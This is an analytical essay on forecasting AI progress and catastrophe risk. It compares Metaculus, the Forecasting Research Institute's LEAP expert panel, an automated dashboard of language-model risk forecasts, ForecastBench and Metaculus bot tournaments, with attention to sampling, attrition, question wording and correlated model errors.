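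Reading a community prediction is also free and quick, whereas *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says that the comments let decision-makers see the reasons behind a forecast. A crowd of strangers may also notice evidence that a panel of specialists misses.

Alexander complains that the platforms cover only a small sample of questions of general interest and sometimes resolve them on technicalities. The number of forecasters also varies between questions. In mid-2026, 59 people had forecast whether the US would pass a law requiring cybersecurity for AI models before 2030, and they gave it an 85% chance. Only three had forecast whether any of a list of AI companies would be nationalised by then.

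An official could reasonably use the first of those numbers as a starting point but should ignore the second question until more people answer it. The official could also watch the Ragnarök questions for sudden changes and read the comments when one occurs, but should not put the 25% into a risk register. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* describes people who copy the median to gain points. On a question with so few active forecasters, a handful of people doing this could make an accidental number look like a settled view.

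## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

When the median on a Metaculus question falls, a visitor to the site can't easily tell whether forecasters changed their minds or different people took part. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the persuasion tournament, avoids this problem by surveying the same people about AI roughly once a month. It sent the first survey in June 2025, published results that November, and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts.

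### Who joined, and what they earn

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The organisers also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. They chose experts to invite using criteria such as citation counts and work on leading AI models, whereas many members of the MIT Delphi panel probably nominated themselves.

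The organisers' lists contained about 4,000 people in the four fields, and 280 of them (7%) completed a survey. The panel's other 59 experts probably came mostly through recommendations. Of the 67 invited superforecasters, 60 took part.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who responded, while staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the proportions invited, their main results hardly changed. But reweighting can correct only for differences that the organisers measured. An economist who agrees to think about AI every month may expect more from it than one of the same age and experience who declines.

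Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the organisers ask participants for written reasons. Experts receive $166.67 per survey, superforecasters $83.33 and members of the public $8. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The organisers also award prizes for the best written reasons and for accuracy, which they measure with proper scoring rules.

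### How many stay

The table shows how many people took part at different points.

| Survey | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of Waves 1 to 3 | 339 | 60 | 1,400 |
| Wave 2 (August–September 2025) | 277 | 58 | 1,022 |
| Wave 3 (autumn 2025) | about 263 | about 56 | about 983 |
| February 2026 | 231 | 55 | 706 |

The Wave 2 counts come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) report, and the Wave 3 counts are estimates from the percentage falls that Murphy and colleagues give for each group. They also say that expert completions fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2. That can't be right, because at most 339 experts completed Wave 1, so the fall to 277 was at most 18%. The 23% probably describes all participants, since the 4% fall they give between Waves 2 and 3 matches the whole panel, while the falls they give for the four kinds of expert combine to about 5%.

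People can skip a month and return, so missing a wave doesn't mean they have left the panel. The best measure of retention is that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, nine months later. At most 399 people completed Wave 1, so at least 66% of them also completed Wave 8. Even if all 60 superforecasters were among the 264, at least 60% of the experts stayed, whereas the persuasion tournament lost about half its experts in four months.

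Payment and the smaller task probably help. A year of LEAP involves about 66 questions over twelve sittings, while the average MIT panellist faced roughly 320 entries in the first round alone.

### What moved in nine months

Most waves consist of new questions, so the panel has produced few forecasts that can be followed over time. The organisers did not repeat a Wave 1 question until Wave 8, in April and May 2026. That question used the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040, which gives an expected level.

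According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. A forecaster could produce the superforecasters' 0.39 rise by moving 39 percentage points of probability up one level.

The institute compared only experts who answered both surveys, so a change in who was on the panel can't explain the rise. Without that restriction, the average could have risen without anyone changing their mind. For example, if 300 experts averaged 7.86 in the first survey and 100 of them, with an average of 7.46, then left, the remaining 200 would average 8.06, an increase equal to the one the institute found. The approaching deadline can't explain the rise either, because nine months less for AI to develop before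 2040 should have lowered the expected level slightly.

The individual changes are harder to interpret. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. If these shares apply to the 264 people, about 40 made a large move up and 29 a large move down. A split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if large moves were equally likely in either direction. Some of those people may have learned something, but others may just have answered differently that day.

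Superforecasters moved towards the experts, and the gap between their averages fell from 0.36 to 0.17. This happened without any organised debate, whereas months of argument in the tournament had left the two groups far apart on extinction. Nine months of AI news may have persuaded forecasters more than other people's arguments did, although the question about AI's impact was also much less contentious than extinction.

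One drawback of following the same people is that panellists who answer questions about AI every month, and can see each other's answers, may gradually come to think differently from colleagues outside the panel. One way to check is to ask a fresh sample the same questions. A separate survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, used the same three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 as LEAP's February wave. In the "slow" scenario AI is a capable assistant, in the "rapid" one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the "moderate" one is in between.

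The median economist on the LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median economist in the separate survey. Superforecasters gave it 15% in LEAP and 10% in the separate survey, and the public gave it 20% and 19%. LEAP's answers came later on average, so news may account for some of the gap. The two groups of economists also came from different lists. The two surveys' forecasts of what would follow rapid progress were much closer. In that scenario, the median LEAP economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.0% a year in 2030, and the median economist in the separate survey expected 3.3%.

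### Catastrophe in a slow world and a rapid one

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table compares the median expert's answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with the 2022 tournament's answers for the same threshold.

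| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

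For 2050 and 2100, the slow scenario gives estimates close to those of the tournament's superforecasters, and the rapid scenario gives estimates close to those of its AI experts. This resemblance may be a coincidence. The two groups probably disagreed about more than the speed of progress, because the superforecasters still gave much lower estimates than the experts when the organisers told both groups to assume that AI could cheaply replace all human labour.

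An official who wants one number can weight the risk in each scenario by that scenario's probability. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, the median LEAP expert's estimate in February, and everything else is treated as slow progress, the overall risk by 2030 is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.08%, or about 0.26%. The same calculation gives 1.8% by 2050 and 3.6% by 2100. These are slight underestimates if moderate progress is more dangerous than slow progress. They also come from medians, so they may not match any one expert's view. The institute's experiment with "1 in X" wording is another reason to be cautious, especially about a figure as small as 0.08%.

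The experts' risk estimates for rapid progress include the effects of whatever they expect to accompany it, which could be a fierce race between companies or better AI tools for defence. The difference in estimated risk between the two scenarios therefore doesn't measure how much risk a government would remove by slowing AI down. Panellists who expected high risk and those who expected low risk agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

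The institute also had each panellist estimate the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, then divided each person's AI risk by their total, which avoids the problems of dividing one median by another. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. The forecast on the comparable Metaculus question, about AI's share of catastrophes before 2100, was 25% at about the same time, lower than the experts' share even for the slow scenario.

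The panel's forecasts for a smaller disaster were much higher. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Fifty deaths is about the toll of a small airliner crash, so these forecasts are almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

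The forecast can be compared with the MIT study's. The median expert gives a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will come by 2031, which implies a chance of about 16% overall. The MIT panel gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by September 2030. It defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something comparably severe. The MIT figure is higher even though most of its thresholds are far harder to meet. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, and the MIT panel's recruitment, which probably favoured worried people, could explain the rest.

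### Too slow on AI progress

The catastrophe questions won't resolve for decades, but actual outcomes have already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts about AI itself. The table includes figures from Todd, a panel member who compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
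| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast was proved wrong soonest. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The score is a crude measure because the set had only 15 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five of them. One extra problem adds almost seven points, but that is too little to explain why AI reached the level forecast for 2030 within weeks.

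The organisers probably contributed to the error in the forecasts of AI use at work. They showed panellists a starting figure of 2% of US work hours for November 2024, but the researchers who produced that figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who expected AI use to double in a year would have forecast 4% from the first figure and about 8% from the second.

Wave 8 included a question about time horizons, which METR measures as the length of software task, in hours a human expert would need, that an AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase from 1.5 hours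 was more than four fifths of the increase experts expected by the end of the year.

The experts' longer forecast doesn't fit well with their shorter one. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months is a doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030. Either the experts thought progress would slow sharply in 2027, or they had not compared their two answers.

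The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In Wave 2, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, by 2027. The median was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, and the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054.

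In their written reasons, the optimists often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Sceptics cited the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The better evidence was public, but panellists had no obvious way to know which authority to believe.

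Many sceptics also relied on the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. If the organisers resolve the question only after an award, those sceptics will score well for 2027 even though OpenAI published its solution in 2026.

These misses mostly reflect the same underestimate of how fast language models would improve, so they shouldn't be counted as separate failures. Panellists did better on the wider economy. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

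### A worried crowd that forecast benchmarks well

Epoch AI scored another group on similar questions. These 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, had taken AI Digest's survey about what would happen in 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

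The self-selected crowd's median forecasts for benchmarks were good. They expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, they forecast 1.1, and the best model scored 1.13. They overestimated one programming benchmark, forecasting 88% when the result was 80.9%, and underestimated a cybersecurity one, forecasting 62% when the result was 82%. In August 2025, Todd forecast for LEAP that the FrontierMath result would be 32% by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. On this question, the crowd of enthusiasts and worriers beat the institute's carefully chosen experts.

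The crowd predicted the consequences of benchmark progress less accurately than the benchmark scores themselves. It gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its internal risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the crowd's average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge its accuracy, but its worst forecast was the one on weapons, which mattered most for catastrophic risk. The crowd also expected AI companies' revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

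Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. Accuracy on the persuasion tournament's short-run questions also didn't distinguish people who were worried about AI risk from those who weren't.

Todd found that AI company leaders made the most accurate forecasts, though they were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen within six months typically took six to 18 months. This is useful evidence that their forecasts aren't mere hype, but Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He does report his own two misses, and in both he expected slower progress than occurred.

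An official can allow for the panel's slowness without asking it new questions. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50% in the earlier calculation raises the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 1.8% to 3%. This correction doesn't change the experts' estimate of how dangerous rapid progress would be, which may be too high or too low.

### The question about the panel's own vote

One of the project's first headline results was that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Readers on a forum popular with effective altruists noticed that the organisers had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

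The expected vote for "rapid" can be very different from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose Hugo, a panel member, thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. He expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. He should expect a vote of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. So an average answer of 23% is compatible with a panel that gives rapid progress only a 10% chance. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which the organisers used, Hugo's best answer is the average, 22.5%. Under absolute error, it would be 15%, the vote he thinks most likely.

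Few panellists are likely to have worked this out while taking the survey. One superforecaster on the panel said publicly that he had answered as if the question asked for a probability. If others did the same, the 23% mixes answers to two different questions, and no later analysis can separate them.

The organisers chose this wording because people will probably still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and the panel's vote gives a result that can be scored and rewarded. The wording also encourages stubborn forecasters to consider what their peers will conclude. But the panel's membership may change between the 2025 forecasts and the 2030 vote. If sceptics leave at a higher rate than others, the share choosing "rapid" will rise regardless of what AI has done, and attrition will affect forecasters' scores.

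By early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its paper and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the project, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Critics also objected that panellists had no option below the slow scenario, which the critics considered ambitious because it included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the organisers replied that panellists who expected slower progress could still choose the slow scenario as the "best matching" one, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached it.

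The Wave 8 question about artificial general intelligence is clearer. It asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%, and the median year, if it happens, was 2050. The definition requires a system to outperform a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. This definition is one reason the date is so much later than the one on Metaculus.

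### How an official could use the panel

If turnout matched that of February 2026, a year of surveys would cost roughly $585,000 in participants' fees, plus prizes and staff. For that, a government could get answers to about 66 questions from more than 200 experts, and could choose the subjects itself. Results would take several weeks. Wave 8 closed on 11 May 2026, and the institute published its summary on 2 June. That is fast enough for drafting a law but too slow for a decision about a model that a company wants to release within days.

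Questions about figures published every year would be the most useful to officials. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. Officials can use each annual report to see which forecast the losses are closer to, although losses could also rise for reasons other than AI.

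Narrowly worded questions can still miss relevant events. The median expert in Wave 9 gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, even though it showed that a government would intervene.

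The institute's summaries can also omit important qualifications. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the Wave 5 summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI overtaking them at forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment supplies the panel's superforecasters and has a commercial interest in whether AI overtakes them, but officials should still read the full report before quoting a median.

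The largest gap is in the catastrophe estimates. Wave 10, in June and July 2026, moved on to possible benefits such as longer lives and higher incomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The institute would have to ask the same people the Wave 9 questions again to show whether their fears are growing. Repeating those questions every six months would take only a small part of the panel's time.

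## Automated weekly risk forecasts by language models

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has answered its catastrophe questions only once. Since September 2026, the institute that runs it has also asked four language models such questions every week and published their answers on a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook. The models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 6%, compared with the human panel's 2%. Nobody will be able to score either forecast for decades, so the case for the Outlook depends on how well language models forecast other things and whether its weekly changes reflect news.

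### Four models and a median

The Forecasting Research Institute uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and allows only one model per family, according to its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute publishes the four forecasts separately and also combines them with an unweighted median.

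The table shows the medians from 10 September 2026. A catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Event | Within 12 months | By end of 2030 | By end of 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with AI as the proximate cause | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

These figures imply that the annual risk from AI rises steeply and then falls. It is 0.01% in the first year, about 0.14% a year from then through 2030, 0.28% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.13% a year after that.

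The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The other two models averaged 6%, so both were between 4.5% and 7.5%, fairly close to GPT-6 Astra and far above Opus 5.

The dashboard also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. An event can reach a threshold through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage. For example, one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which is $2.2 million per death. A cyberattack could therefore reach it through economic damage alone.

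The institute also asks how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. Each model first forecasts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming the top score equals the 75th percentile of that forecast, a level it gives a one in four chance of being exceeded. In September, this assumption raised the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

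The median forecast for the top score on 10 March 2027 was 176. Claude Fable 5.2 had already scored 174 by 11 November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). With four months left, the high-capability forecast may turn out to be the relevant one. In 2026, Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable.

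### Parity on ForecastBench

The institute trusts such forecasts mainly because of ForecastBench, its own benchmark of questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasters reply. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records of armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia data. The other half are market questions from four forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites as examples the questions of whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

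*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best models in October 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best of these systems, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The Cassi AI system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

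Harford (2026) gives the overall forecasting scores as of that autumn in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* The scores use an index on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, so the best human and AI forecasters do much better than guesswork but are far from perfect.

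The institute cautions that it last questioned superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It also notes that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that they support parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, adds that the 2024 group worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and revision are essential to superforecasters' normal method. This complaint is fair and suggests that the benchmark understates what a superforecaster team can do.

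Cassi's system, which reached parity, is also not part of the Outlook. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised systems like this one. The Outlook's models have search tools, which should help, but July's result doesn't measure their accuracy.

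### The price in the prompt

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the site's price or crowd forecast from ten days earlier. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts to measure how much the forecasters added to it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correction for multiple tests. Cassi and the superforecasters slightly beat the market when tested separately. Testing them separately was reasonable because other people had singled out both beforehand.

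The institute runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders were already nearly certain of the answers.

There is no well-informed market price for an AI catastrophe by 2050 to give a model. The Outlook's models can look things up and have more tools than the baseline models had, so the 51.5 is probably too pessimistic a guide to their performance. But they may look up other people's forecasts. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions only as well as the market did. In one of its rationales, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A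 model that researches AI catastrophe in the same way will find the persuasion tournament, the Metaculus questions and the institute's own panel. Its answer would then be partly a summary of the human estimates it is supposed to supplement. Readers can check how often this happens because the models list their main sources.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has tested bots against its own professional forecasters since 2024, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It combines the ten best bots into one team and ten professionals into another, and compares the two teams on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

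| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the professionals' remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The professionals still do better as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

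The questions were short-term. In spring, the bot and professional teams both answered 99 questions that settled between January and May 2026. Typical examples, according to Metaculus, were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the 99 questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

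In the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls these "more like exhibition results" than strict tests. He is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He attributes the change mainly to speed, because a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

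This evidence makes it reasonable to trust a good AI system about as much as a good human forecaster on questions that will be settled within a few months and have plenty of public data. Good Judgment reports that some superforecasters say AI does worse where data are sparse. Forecasts of catastrophe have to rely on sparse data.

### Delphi rounds with model personas

The Outlook's models work separately, but Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put language models through the rounds of a Delphi study. Five copies of one model each receive the same evidence and a persona, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written rationale. Another model, acting as facilitator, sends them an anonymous summary, and they revise their estimates. A human Delphi with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

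Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for different AI agents. They hid one result and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results and were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two, so the estimates depended on that information.

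This test doesn't show that the Delphi rounds help, because the panel answered only once and received no feedback. It is also easier than forecasting a catastrophe, since the panel could see similar agents' results. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than any the panel had seen. The personas' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

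The second test compared the model panels with three human ones. In a study of how much AI would help people to write malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of five points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The developers of the ransomware risk model had put it to both human and simulated experts. On that model, the language model panels came close to the humans on probabilities but not on the numbers of attackers and attempts. For ice sheets, the models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, compared with the humans' 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

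One disagreement came from a misunderstanding of the ransomware question, which listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the personas multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the size of the payment when a victim does pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Finding and fixing the same error in a human study would have required reconvening the panel. They also gave GPT-5.1 ice-sheet observations made after the human study, which lowered its median estimates by 11% to 28%.

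The personas added little diversity. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. The agreement after the final round therefore came mostly from using the same model repeatedly. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by the disagreement between models. The Outlook uses four different models, so its published range of 1.5% to 7.5% is more informative than a narrow range from five personas would be.

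### When the panel changes overnight

Language models can answer many questions repeatedly without the dropout and fatigue that can affect human panels. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the same survey question five times at every available reasoning setting, all in a single day. A dashboard can update forecasts for many time horizons and levels of harm every week, and it can rerun them all on the day of a serious incident.

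The institute replaces models as better ones appear, so the median forecast can change even when there is no news. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Claude Opus 5.5 was tied for first on the capabilities index and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1. If those models were eligible, the Outlook's panel would have had to change within two months of its launch.

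If a new model that answers like Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the two lowest forecasts for 2050 would both be 1.5%, and the median would fall from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%. A newspaper could then report that the risk of an AI catastrophe had nearly halved in a week.

Replacing models might also steadily raise the forecast. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for a model costing $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one costing $16. A rule that always selects the most capable models could therefore raise the forecast even if the world stayed the same. The newer models' forecasts may be more accurate, but the increase would not be evidence that the danger had changed.

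To deal with this, the institute could run the old and new models side by side for a few weeks and report the change only for models present throughout, much as it compared only experts who had answered both surveys. Running each model several times on the same day would also help. In Kauk's data, only about 54% of the variation in single answers came from stable differences between models and settings, and the rest came from differences between repeated runs. That implies that a model's answers vary by roughly four percentage points around its own average, on a question where the median answer was 10%. Kauk's models had no web access, and the Outlook's may be steadier, but a small weekly change is probably noise.

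### Shared errors

Averaging works best when forecasters make different mistakes. The models learned from much of the same text, and Kauk's results suggest that they have absorbed similar views. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of AI researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed even more closely. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

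If the errors of any two models in a panel of four have a correlation of 0.8, the four provide only about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters (4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8)). The Outlook's four launch models also came from only two companies. Adding more models doesn't easily fix this, because weak ones make the combined forecast worse. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

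The shared error probably matters most in forecasts of AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters both underestimate this progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which it did in September. If the Outlook's models also underestimate progress, their forecasts for 2030 are likely to be too low, and combining them won't correct that.

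### Rare events and "what if" questions

Forecasting tournaments hardly test probabilities as small as 0.01%, because few of their questions require forecasters to distinguish between tiny probabilities. The institute's parity result therefore can't show whether the Outlook's short-run figures are accurate to within a factor of ten.

The conditional forecasts have even less support. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 essay, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute expected results from a new test within a few months. Until those results are available, the factor of 1.42 is a rough indication at best.

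Even an accurate conditional forecast wouldn't show what slowing AI down would achieve, and the same is true of the human panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress. Institute researchers are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test how well AI systems can tell cause from correlation. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what it causes, which isn't possible in the real world.

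### Judging their own kind

The evidence so far suggests that the Outlook's models don't give reassuring answers about the danger of systems like themselves, even though training affects the opinions that models express and the companies that trained them sell those systems. Their forecast for 2050 is higher than the human panel's, and 88% of the answers in Kauk's study named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Kauk also raises the possibility that capable models have information about their own abilities that people lack. But newer models may instead have been trained on more of the same published estimates, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

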